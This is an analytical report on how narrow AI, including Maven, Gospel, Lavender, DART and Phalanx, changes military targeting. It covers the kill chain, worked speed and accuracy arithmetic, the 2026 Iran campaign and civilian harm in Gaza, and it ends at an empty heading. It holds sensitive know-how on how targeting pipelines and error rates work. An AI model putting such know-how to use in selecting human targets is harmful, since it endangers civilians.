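# How narrow AI changes the conduct of war, and the case for planning before superhuman AI

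## What narrow military AI is and where it is used

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many limited jobs, such as picking vehicles out of drone video, steering a missile towards a tank, or checking whether a deployment plan will work. None of these programs could run a headquarters, but together they already change the speed and scale of fighting. This report examines the claim that these changes need plans of their own, and that defence planners should rewrite doctrine, training and rules of engagement now rather than wait for more capable systems. Much of that planning would still apply if machines came to exceed human ability in every field.

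### Narrow, general and superhuman AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) described narrow AI as systems "designed to do deliberately constrained tasks". One of his examples was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. He put narrow AI at one end of a continuum and a superintelligent system, able to solve a broad class of problems, at the other. The debate often uses two terms for AI toward the superintelligent end. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superhuman AI exceeds the best people at most of them.

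The line between narrow and general AI was easier to draw in 2018. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can translate, write code, summarise reports and answer questions, so it is not narrow in Horowitz's sense. But an army can give it one limited job, and for a planner that is a narrow use. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers combine several models in one system. Image-recognition models find tanks or aircraft in sensor feeds, other models sort through phone calls and radar signals, and a language model turns the results into a briefing. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, advertises a platform that lets officers ask about its recommendations in plain English. The Pentagon has also begun to deploy versions of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, tuned for military work, according to *DOD poised to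 move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Suppose a system of this sort proposes a warehouse as a target. An image model found the trucks, a second program matched the radio traffic, and a language model wrote the paragraph that the approving officer reads. If the paragraph omits a report that a clinic moved into the building last month, the officer cannot weigh that fact, however good the image recognition was. The language model can thus affect the strike without choosing the target or firing a weapon. Planners therefore need to identify what each component does and where its output goes next. Wood and colleagues go further and would drop the word "AI" from policy debates wherever possible, so that people have to name the system they mean. That is good advice for anyone writing a contract or a rule, but it is harder to follow when discussing how all these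 systems together affect a war.

### The vocabulary of targeting

The kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. The slowest step limits the speed of the whole chain, so a force that finds targets in a minute but takes a day to approve them still needs more than a day to strike.

Tempo is the rate at which a force observes, decides and acts, relative to its enemy. The standard model comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Davis, in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, says the two basic advantages of processing battlefield information quickly are speed and range, since a force that moves faster is harder to hit. Because tempo is relative, a force gains nothing if its enemy speeds up equally, but both sides then have less time to check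 their actions.

A decision-support system is software that sorts information and recommends actions to the person making the decision. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones followed decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. In Boyd's terms, these systems mostly help with observing and orienting, and some also help with deciding by ranking the options.

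An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. A fairly simple gun can therefore qualify, while an elaborate program that only recommends targets does not.

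Under human approval, a person must agree before each attack; military writers say that the person is "in the loop". Under human supervision, or "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself unless a person stops it. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the attack goes ahead under supervision but not under approval.

Governments have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads the US directive as contrasting such weapons with human-supervised ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, asks only whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention, a view that ICRC (2026) also attributes to many states. A supervised weapon in automatic mode meets that test. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions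 Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate the categories, which risks dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that Pentagon officials and world leaders have cited a US requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition itself.

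### What changes and what stays the same

Claims about narrow AI in war concern war's character, which is how people fight, including their weapons, organisation and pace. Military theorists distinguish this from war's nature, which is organised violence for political ends. That idea is usually traced to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who called war a continuation of politics by other means.

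Horowitz uses the machine gun to show how a technology alters the character of war. It helped the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. Governments still fought for political reasons and still had to decide when to stop. The example also shows why it is risky to forecast from the technology alone, since the gun's effect depended on who had it and what else was on the battlefield.

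### Where armed forces use it

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which go into many kinds of equipment, rather than to a particular weapon. AI's military uses therefore have little in common beyond the software.

Narrow AI suits intelligence analysis because sensors collect far more than analysts can look at. The US company Primer sells a program that, by the company's account, scans intercepted audio for Russian speech, filters out music and interference, translates what remains and summarises it in a few bullet points. Wood and colleagues warn that a program with the wrong training could flag a harmless regional expression as suspicious.

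Targeting systems use similar inputs but produce recommendations to attack. Israel's armed forces use Gospel, a system that combines drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. A companion system, Lavender, ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal action. The Pentagon's counterpart, the Maven Smart System, has more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

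In weapon guidance, the software takes over close to the target. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose algorithm can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without the operator. Its developers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make only about four to nine hours of film, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill a vehicle's crew. The comparison may be a little unfair, since training images can vary much more than neighbouring frames of a film. It is also hard to tell from the number of images alone which vehicles they show, in what weather, or behind what camouflage.

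For cyber operations, Davis describes software that probes and maps an enemy's networks to find weak points or single out particular accounts. Defenders can use similar methods to spot intrusions and anomalies in their own systems. Armed forces seldom disclose such operations, and his account is general.

The use of AI in headquarters planning has a longer public record. In the 1990s, US Air Force staff used the Air Campaign Planning Tool, which led them through the steps of a plan, tied each step to an objective and highlighted missing parts (Fikes and Garvey, 2020, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*). They used it in major exercises and to plan missions that enforced no-fly zones after the 1991 Gulf War. In studies, SOFTools, a later program for special-operations units, cut planning time to a quarter, which left more time for rehearsal.

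### Logistics and the DART tool

The best-known early case comes from transport. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began to move a large force to Saudi Arabia. Planners kept track of such deployments in big databases that listed what had to move and when. Creating or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), a document by the tool's makers.

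DART brought this work to a desktop workstation. A planner could see the movements on a map, edit them and run a transport simulation. The planner could then compare the capacity of ships, aircraft and ports with what the plan required, change the plan and run the simulation again. Developers worked on DART intensively in the autumn of 1990, and the US commands responsible for transport and for Europe used it that winter.

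Berliner and colleagues write that DART cut the time between running a simulation and acting on its results to minutes, when it had often been days. Fikes and Garvey, who call DART the first major operational deployment of AI by the military, report that feasibility estimates that used to take four days came back within hours. The first figure covers a single round of revision, and the second covers a whole estimate. Neither comes from a controlled comparison, and the people who built DART reported the larger gain. Still, even the smaller gain, from days to hours, is hard to explain away.

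DART only tested plans that people had written. It did not schedule the flights. The Military Airlift Command, which averaged more than 100 airlift missions a day, had a separate system for that called ADANS, according to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*. Berliner and colleagues concluded that, once the computing was fast, the main limit on analysing a plan was the planner's ability to use the new tools. They also expected easier access to the data to create a need for more accurate data. Maven, a newer platform, now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

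### Automatic air defence

A missile flying at a ship leaves the crew seconds to react, so navies have long let machines fire in that situation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) dates the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, to the Second World War. The modern precedent is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx runs a kill chain without help, in which it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

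The software uses simple rules to check whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range that the crew can adjust. Operators of air defences generally also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Many missile-defence systems also send out an electronic query, but this can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, because one that doesn't answer may be either hostile or an airliner.

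Air defence systems typically have a mode in which an operator must approve each launch and a supervised mode in which the weapon fires within set parameters while an operator watches and can abort. Patriot, the land-based missile defence that the US Army fielded in the 1980s, has both, and the choice depends on the threat. SIPRI assumes that last-ditch guns such as Phalanx normally run in the supervised mode. British naval vessels carry Phalanx, and Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that it can reportedly track six targets at once. On ships with Aegis, a larger US combat system, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. At least 89 countries own automatic air defences.

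So armed forces let a machine decide when to fire, in one narrow setting, more than forty years ago. But Phalanx follows fixed rules and would hardly count as AI under the definition Wood and colleagues adopt, which includes learning from data. Its record is therefore little evidence of how well software trained on data picks targets. Its task is also easier, because the gun defends a small area, usually at sea, against objects recognisable by their speed and course. Even so, fatal errors have happened, and *Meaning-less human control*, Bode and Watts's study of 28 air defence systems, examines several. Meanwhile, the ICRC sees a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, forces may use autonomous weapons.

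### The duties a planner must meet

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to every other means of warfare. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists three principles that any use of force must respect. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians by verifying the target, choosing the means and timing carefully, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

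Distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians, is fairly easy to satisfy with a gun that fires only at fast objects on a collision course with a warship, and far harder with software that sorts people in a city. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires judging the value of a particular strike at a particular moment, which a speed or trajectory threshold cannot do. The ICRC holds that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. That points to the officer who accepts a decision-support system's recommendation, or to the commander who activates an autonomous weapon and must judge beforehand what it will meet. States disagree about what existing rules require for autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* calls for new binding rules on the ground that the existing ones leave some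 questions open.

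## Estimating how much AI speeds up the path from detection to strike

Every step in the kill chain takes time, including the checks that the law requires before an attack. US officials say AI has cut some of this work from days to seconds. A planner who uses such a figure needs to know which step it covers. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software.

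### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In a written statement to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days in front of the video feeds (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The project's engineers built image-recognition models to alert analysts when something of interest appeared. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, grew out of this work and now covers the path from detection to strike. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that it become a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget.

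CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the platform works, using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. At the detection stage, image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Part of the gain therefore comes from finding targets that nobody would otherwise have seen, which a figure for minutes saved per target leaves out.

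The analyst must then work out what the object is by combining the picture with radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Before Maven, this could involve several disconnected systems and paper printouts from different terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, his estimate means that software that did all the collecting could make an analyst's work more than thirty times faster without improving the analysis. Maven shows the sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.

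Next, the staff narrow the candidates to lawful targets and prioritize them. Maven sends each request up the chain of command for approval. An algorithm matches weapons to targets by proposing aircraft or other assets and ranking them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A user can then order the strike from the same screen. For artillery, once a person has approved the target, the software sends the order directly to the system that controls the guns, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. Stanley said in March that people used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to another by hand.

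After the strike, users watch the result through drone or satellite feeds and store their damage assessments in Maven. This stage also affects tempo, because a force that does not know whether it destroyed a target may waste a second strike on it or leave it working.

Maven also contains a large language model, which during the Iran campaign was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a former Navy intelligence officer, describes Claude as helping planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the same agency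 told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster, and that language models had made it another five times faster.

Those two factors multiply to fifty, but CSIS, which reports them, does not explain what the official measured. There is also reason to doubt the factor of five. Palantir's chief technology officer said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Other models may do the job equally well, and the government has said in a court filing that it also used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). But the language model may also matter less to the speed of targeting than the official believed.

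### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that detecting a target takes 20 minutes, identifying it 60, reviewing the proposed attack 30 and carrying out the strike 40, for a total of 150 minutes. Software then cuts identification to 1 minute and changes nothing else. The last column assumes one team at each stage, working around the clock on one target at a time.

| Stage | Minutes before | Minutes after | Daily capacity after |
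|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 20 | 72 |
| Identification | 60 | 1 | 1,440 |
| Review | 30 | 30 | 48 |
| Strike | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Whole chain | 150 | 91 | 36 |

Identification is now 60 times faster, but the whole chain is only about 1.6 times faster, taking 91 minutes instead of 150, a saving of 39 percent. Even instant identification would only cut the total to 90 minutes. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a 60-fold speedup that a commander would not see in the time to strike.

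Daily output, by contrast, depends on the slowest stage. Before the change, identification limited output to 24 targets a day. Now the strike stage limits it to 36, so output rises by half. If the commander adds a second strike team, review becomes the slowest stage and output rises to 48, although each target still takes 91 minutes.

Which number matters depends on the target. If a mobile missile launcher drives off after 100 minutes, only the new chain is fast enough to hit it. For bunkers that have stood in the same place for years, the time per target hardly matters, and daily output is the useful figure.

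In this example, detection also supplies more targets than the later stages can handle. It produces 72 a day, but reviewers can handle only 48 and the strike team 36. Each day therefore adds 24 targets to those waiting for review and 12 to those approved and waiting for a strike. The 91-minute figure then holds only for targets that are moved ahead of others, and the information about the rest gets older while they wait. The obvious way to shorten the review queue is to spend less time on review, and planners should expect commanders to come under pressure to do that.

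### The 72-hour air plan

In practice, the stages overlap, and some of the slowest have little to do with finding targets. An air strike needs an aircraft, a crew and a suitable weapon, and often tankers and escorts. US air commands plan all this in a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), breaks this cycle into steps to identify where AI could help.

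Staff have 12 hours to set objectives, 24 to develop and list targets, 30 to choose weapons and allocate aircraft, and 6 to write the orders. Target listing and weapon planning overlap by 12 hours, and the orders go out 12 hours before the day's operations begin. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before operations begin. According to an eyewitness, the delay frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he had to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. A separate process handles surprise targets faster, but only a few aircraft stand ready for it.

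Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the largest gains in listing targets, allocating aircraft and writing the orders. Allocation, which resembles the routing problem parcel companies solve every day, takes 12 to 18 hours, and they think software could reduce that to a few. If "a few" means three and nothing else changes, the cycle would shorten by 9 to 15 hours, or roughly 13 to 21 percent. They doubt that AI can reliably choose the right weapon for each target, a task that still takes experienced people. They count 60 hours of the cycle as open to acceleration, but this total counts overlapping stages separately, and the work spans 48 hours of elapsed time.

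They found no publicly reported tool that manages the whole cycle. They think the main obstacle is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. They also point out that artillery units that find targets faster will run out of ammunition sooner. Units' reports on their remaining stocks are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate, so resupply may become the slowest stage once targeting speeds up.

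### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The evidence on staff numbers comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army command. Its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. The corps and the software's developers kept revising it in 90-day cycles. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven eventually matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

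This is a hundredfold saving in people for the same performance, which does not mean that targets get hit a hundred times sooner. The comparison is also imperfect, because the corps worked up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, which is easier than war, and because satellites and networks improved over the two decades between the two cells. The study leaves out details of the system because the system is still in use, so outsiders cannot check how performance was measured. I still expect much of the saving to be real, because so much of the old work was copying information between systems.

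A commander can use such a saving to cut staff or to run more cells at once. Army leaders hope to run more cells. Their goal is to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, which would give a cell of 20 people 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

### The figures from the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days. The figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours became public mainly through press reports. Georgia Tech's article cites The Washington Post for it, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, qualifies it with "reportedly". The total of more than 13,000 targets comes from Central Command, and Stanley repeated it to Congress. Both figures count what US forces hit, whether or not it was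 a correct target, and a girls' school in the town of Minab was among the sites struck on the first day.

The total works out at about 340 targets a day, and the pace fell as the campaign went on. By about 11 March, the twelfth day, US forces had struck more than 5,500 targets, according to defence-industry.eu. That implies about 410 a day from the second day to the twelfth, and about 290 a day from then until the end. Meanwhile, classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, 2026). Peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, rose about 45-fold. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity produced.

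CSIS calls the first day's count a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That would put the old limit at about 100 targets a day, which seems to conflict with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's remark that the air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets for each day of flying. By that standard, the campaign's daily average of 340 was not new, and only the first day was unusual. US planners could also have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The tenfold figure may better measure how fast staff can find and process new targets than how many targets a force can strike.

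The claims about time are even less specific. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools can turn processes of hours or days into seconds, but he did not name the processes. Stanley told Congress that Maven had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds" and, in the same statement, that synchronising targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. The whole path to a strike cannot take seconds, because the aircraft still has to fly there, so his two figures must describe different pieces of work.

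The clearest figure is for warnings to aircrew. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool now gets threat intelligence into cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. This step is now 400 to 900 times faster, so a crew can turn away from a missile battery that it would otherwise have learned about too late. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Conley also told senators the data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". The Air Force lost 24 Reaper drones in the same operation, according to HeliOps. Nobody has published an estimate of how many aircraft would have gone down without the tool, so these losses do not refute Conley's claim.

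AI probably accounts for most of the speedup in cockpit warnings, since Conley compares the same step before and after. Nobody has published enough to estimate, even roughly, how much AI contributed to the number of targets struck. That number also depends on aircraft, munitions, air defences, target lists drawn up in advance, and how many people are doing the work. Stanley reported a fourfold increase in Maven's users. According to Georgia Tech's article, the software also relies on decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled staff. A fair test would record how long each stage took for similar targets with and without Maven, and would separate targets found during the war from those already on file.

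### Whether tempo brings victory

Cooper told senators in May that the campaign had achieved all of its objectives, which were to "significantly degrade" Iran's military capabilities, according to CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened*. He said that US forces had destroyed more than 90 percent of Iran's 8,000 naval mines, but acknowledged that Iran could still threaten ships. His claim of success is about military damage, and it can be true even if the United States does not get what it went to war for.

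By July US forces were bombing again, this time around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf oil leaves by sea. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), Cooper advised stopping after two weeks because the bombing had reached the limit of its effectiveness. He reported that it had weakened Iran's ability to attack ships but had used up most of the targets. According to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), a shortage of interceptor missiles and diplomacy led by Oman also influenced President Trump's decision to pause.

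Some later accounts overstate this by saying that the United States ran out of targets in all of Iran. According to Ynet's *CENTCOM commander recommended halting Hormuz bombings*, Cooper saw no point in continuing unless the United States returned to large-scale combat to hit the 20 percent of Epic Fury targets that it had not yet struck. If the 13,000 targets already hit were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 remained, which would have taken less than ten days to hit at the campaign's average pace. Faster targeting would have made little difference at that point, because the United States still had to decide whether to resume a full-scale war.

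An enemy can also rebuild what strikes destroy. Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026) reported that by the end of August US officials were weighing new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding the radar and missiles it used against ships. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the strait, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

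Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that forces use targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, but that the systems don't assess whether more strikes lead to success. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, John Arquilla (2026) treats Iran as one more case in which strategic air power failed, this time with AI support.

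The war's outcome partly supports Feldstein, because a very high rate of strikes was not enough. The speed may still have helped, since a slower campaign might have lost more aircraft or left Iran with more missiles. The United States also fought long, indecisive wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan without these tools. Speed gives an advantage when the enemy has to react in time to avoid losing. But Iran only had to survive, rebuild and remain able to threaten a tanker now and then, which it could do slowly.

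Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces cannot know whether AI tools help unless they assess the effects of the operations that use them. He was talking about civilian harm, but the same applies to strategy. In the Strait of Hormuz, a planner could track how many ships get through each week and how quickly Iran replaces its radars and launchers, as well as the number of targets struck.

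## Judging whether a targeting system picks the right targets

Counting strikes does not show whether they hit what the staff believed they were hitting. Developers and armed forces often answer that question with a single accuracy figure, such as 90 percent, but the same figure can describe a good system or a terrible one, depending on what the testers counted and how rare real targets are among the people or objects the software screens.

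### What "90 percent accurate" leaves out

A hypothetical program screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are combatants. It correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The same arithmetic applies to any such system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

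The program names 6,700 people, of whom 1,800, or 27 percent, are combatants. Most of the names are wrong because there are 49 times as many non-combatants as combatants, so even a small error rate among non-combatants adds many names to the list.

A vendor could truthfully say that this program finds 90 percent of combatants, or that it classifies 95 percent of people correctly. A commander could not tell from either number that almost three-quarters of the people on the list do not belong there. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 98 percent of people correctly but find no combatants. The program would have to wrongly flag only 200 of the other 98,000 people, or 0.2 percent instead of 5 percent, for its list to be 90 percent correct while still including 1,800 combatants.

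The assumption that 2 percent are combatants is close to Israel's estimate for Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a classified military database lists 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, or about 2 percent of 2.3 million residents. If half of the people screened were combatants, 95 percent of the people the same program named would be combatants. A program's performance on a test range full of enemy vehicles is therefore very weak evidence of how it would perform in a city.

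The result also depends on the cutoff score users choose, because programs of this kind usually score each person or object and flag those above the cutoff. Suppose a commander who wants more targets lowers the cutoff. This raises the share of combatants flagged to 95 percent but doubles the share of other people flagged, to 10 percent. The list grows by 5,000 names, only 100 of which are combatants, and the share of combatants on the list falls to 16 percent.

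If the error rate stays the same, more strikes mean more mistakes. In the Iran campaign, which had more than 13,000 targets, an error rate of 1 percent would mean more than 130 wrong targets. Better software may not make up for this. If it halves the error rate from 10 to 5 percent while the force goes from 100 strikes to 300, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 15. The extra strikes might still shorten the war or replace shelling that would have killed more people, but a commander who relies on that argument needs evidence for it.

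### Where the errors come from

An average error rate also doesn't show what caused the errors, and different causes need different remedies. Some errors come from stale data: the record was correct when an analyst made it, but the place has since changed. Better image recognition does not prevent these errors if nobody looks at a new image. Planners need a date on every fact and a rule for when staff must check it again.

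Wrong labels are harder to notice. Software learns from examples that people have labelled, so if the labels are wrong, it learns the mistake and may still score well in a test that uses the same labels. Missing examples cause a related problem. An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that Israel's Gospel system had data on what was a target but lacked data on what was not, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence they had examined and rejected.

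Software also does worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that Maven's first-generation models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy, and at times less than 10 percent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Current models are surely better, but a force that moves from desert to forest, or from summer to winter, still needs to test its software again before relying on an earlier accuracy score.

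The last cause is a false assumption that nobody checks. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, after which the commander on the ground called for an attack on it. The US broadcaster NPR later interviewed a survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

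If Barakat's account is right, the image recognition correctly detected a vehicle, and Barisha would count as a success in a test of vehicle detection. The error was treating a vehicle near the compound as hostile, and no improvement in detection would have corrected that.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender ranks people. Aviv Kohavi, who led Israel's armed forces until 2023, said the division using Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, up from 50 a year in Gaza before that. In early November 2023, about a month into the Gaza war, the military said the division had identified more than 12,000 targets. These figures count the targets produced, but there is no comparable public figure for how many of the buildings Gospel identified correctly.

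More is known about Lavender, mostly from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the list.

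This 90 percent is the share of flagged people who were correctly identified, so it is far better than the 27 percent in the worked example. It still implies 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000, and the officers' accounts suggest that the real number was higher. One who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said it used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term just as loosely, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as correct. Another officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that attacks used a lower threshold on days without enough targets. A sample taken at a higher threshold does not show how accurate the list was on those days.

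According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant giving his phone to a son, a brother or someone he hardly knew. The army would then bomb that person's home. Even when the software correctly identified the phone's previous owner, it could be wrong about who was carrying it.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women. That check catches women whom the software flagged by mistake, but not men. In the worked example, if half of the 4,900 wrongly flagged people were women, removing them would raise the share of correct names from 27 to 42 percent and leave 2,450 wrong names on the list.

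One person spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking each name for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which a team of 100 analysts could complete in about 23 eight-hour days. That is slow for an army at war, but possible. The officers said that commanders constantly pressed them for more targets, and one argued that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time.

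The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected these claims in a reply to The Guardian. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that analysts must independently verify every target and that procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each.

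Fortune (2024) cautioned that it could not verify the accounts of the unnamed officers. But the IDF's denial that it uses predictive software is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which +972 Magazine also obtained. In it, the commander of an Israeli military AI centre described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The use of ranking is therefore fairly well established, but only the officers' accounts support the claim that reviews took 20 seconds. The IDF's statement about its directives does not settle how carefully targets were reviewed, since officers in a hurry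 can skip a check that a directive requires.

Strikes on correctly identified targets can still kill many civilians. The officers said that the army often bombed junior militants at home, and that in the first weeks it accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each one. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If a bomb kills all of them, 91 percent of the dead are civilians, even though the software identified the militant correctly. The estimate that at least 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians likewise depends on where, how and with what weapons the army attacked, as well as on whom it attacked, so it is not an error rate for Lavender. The IDF says that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

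### The school in Minab

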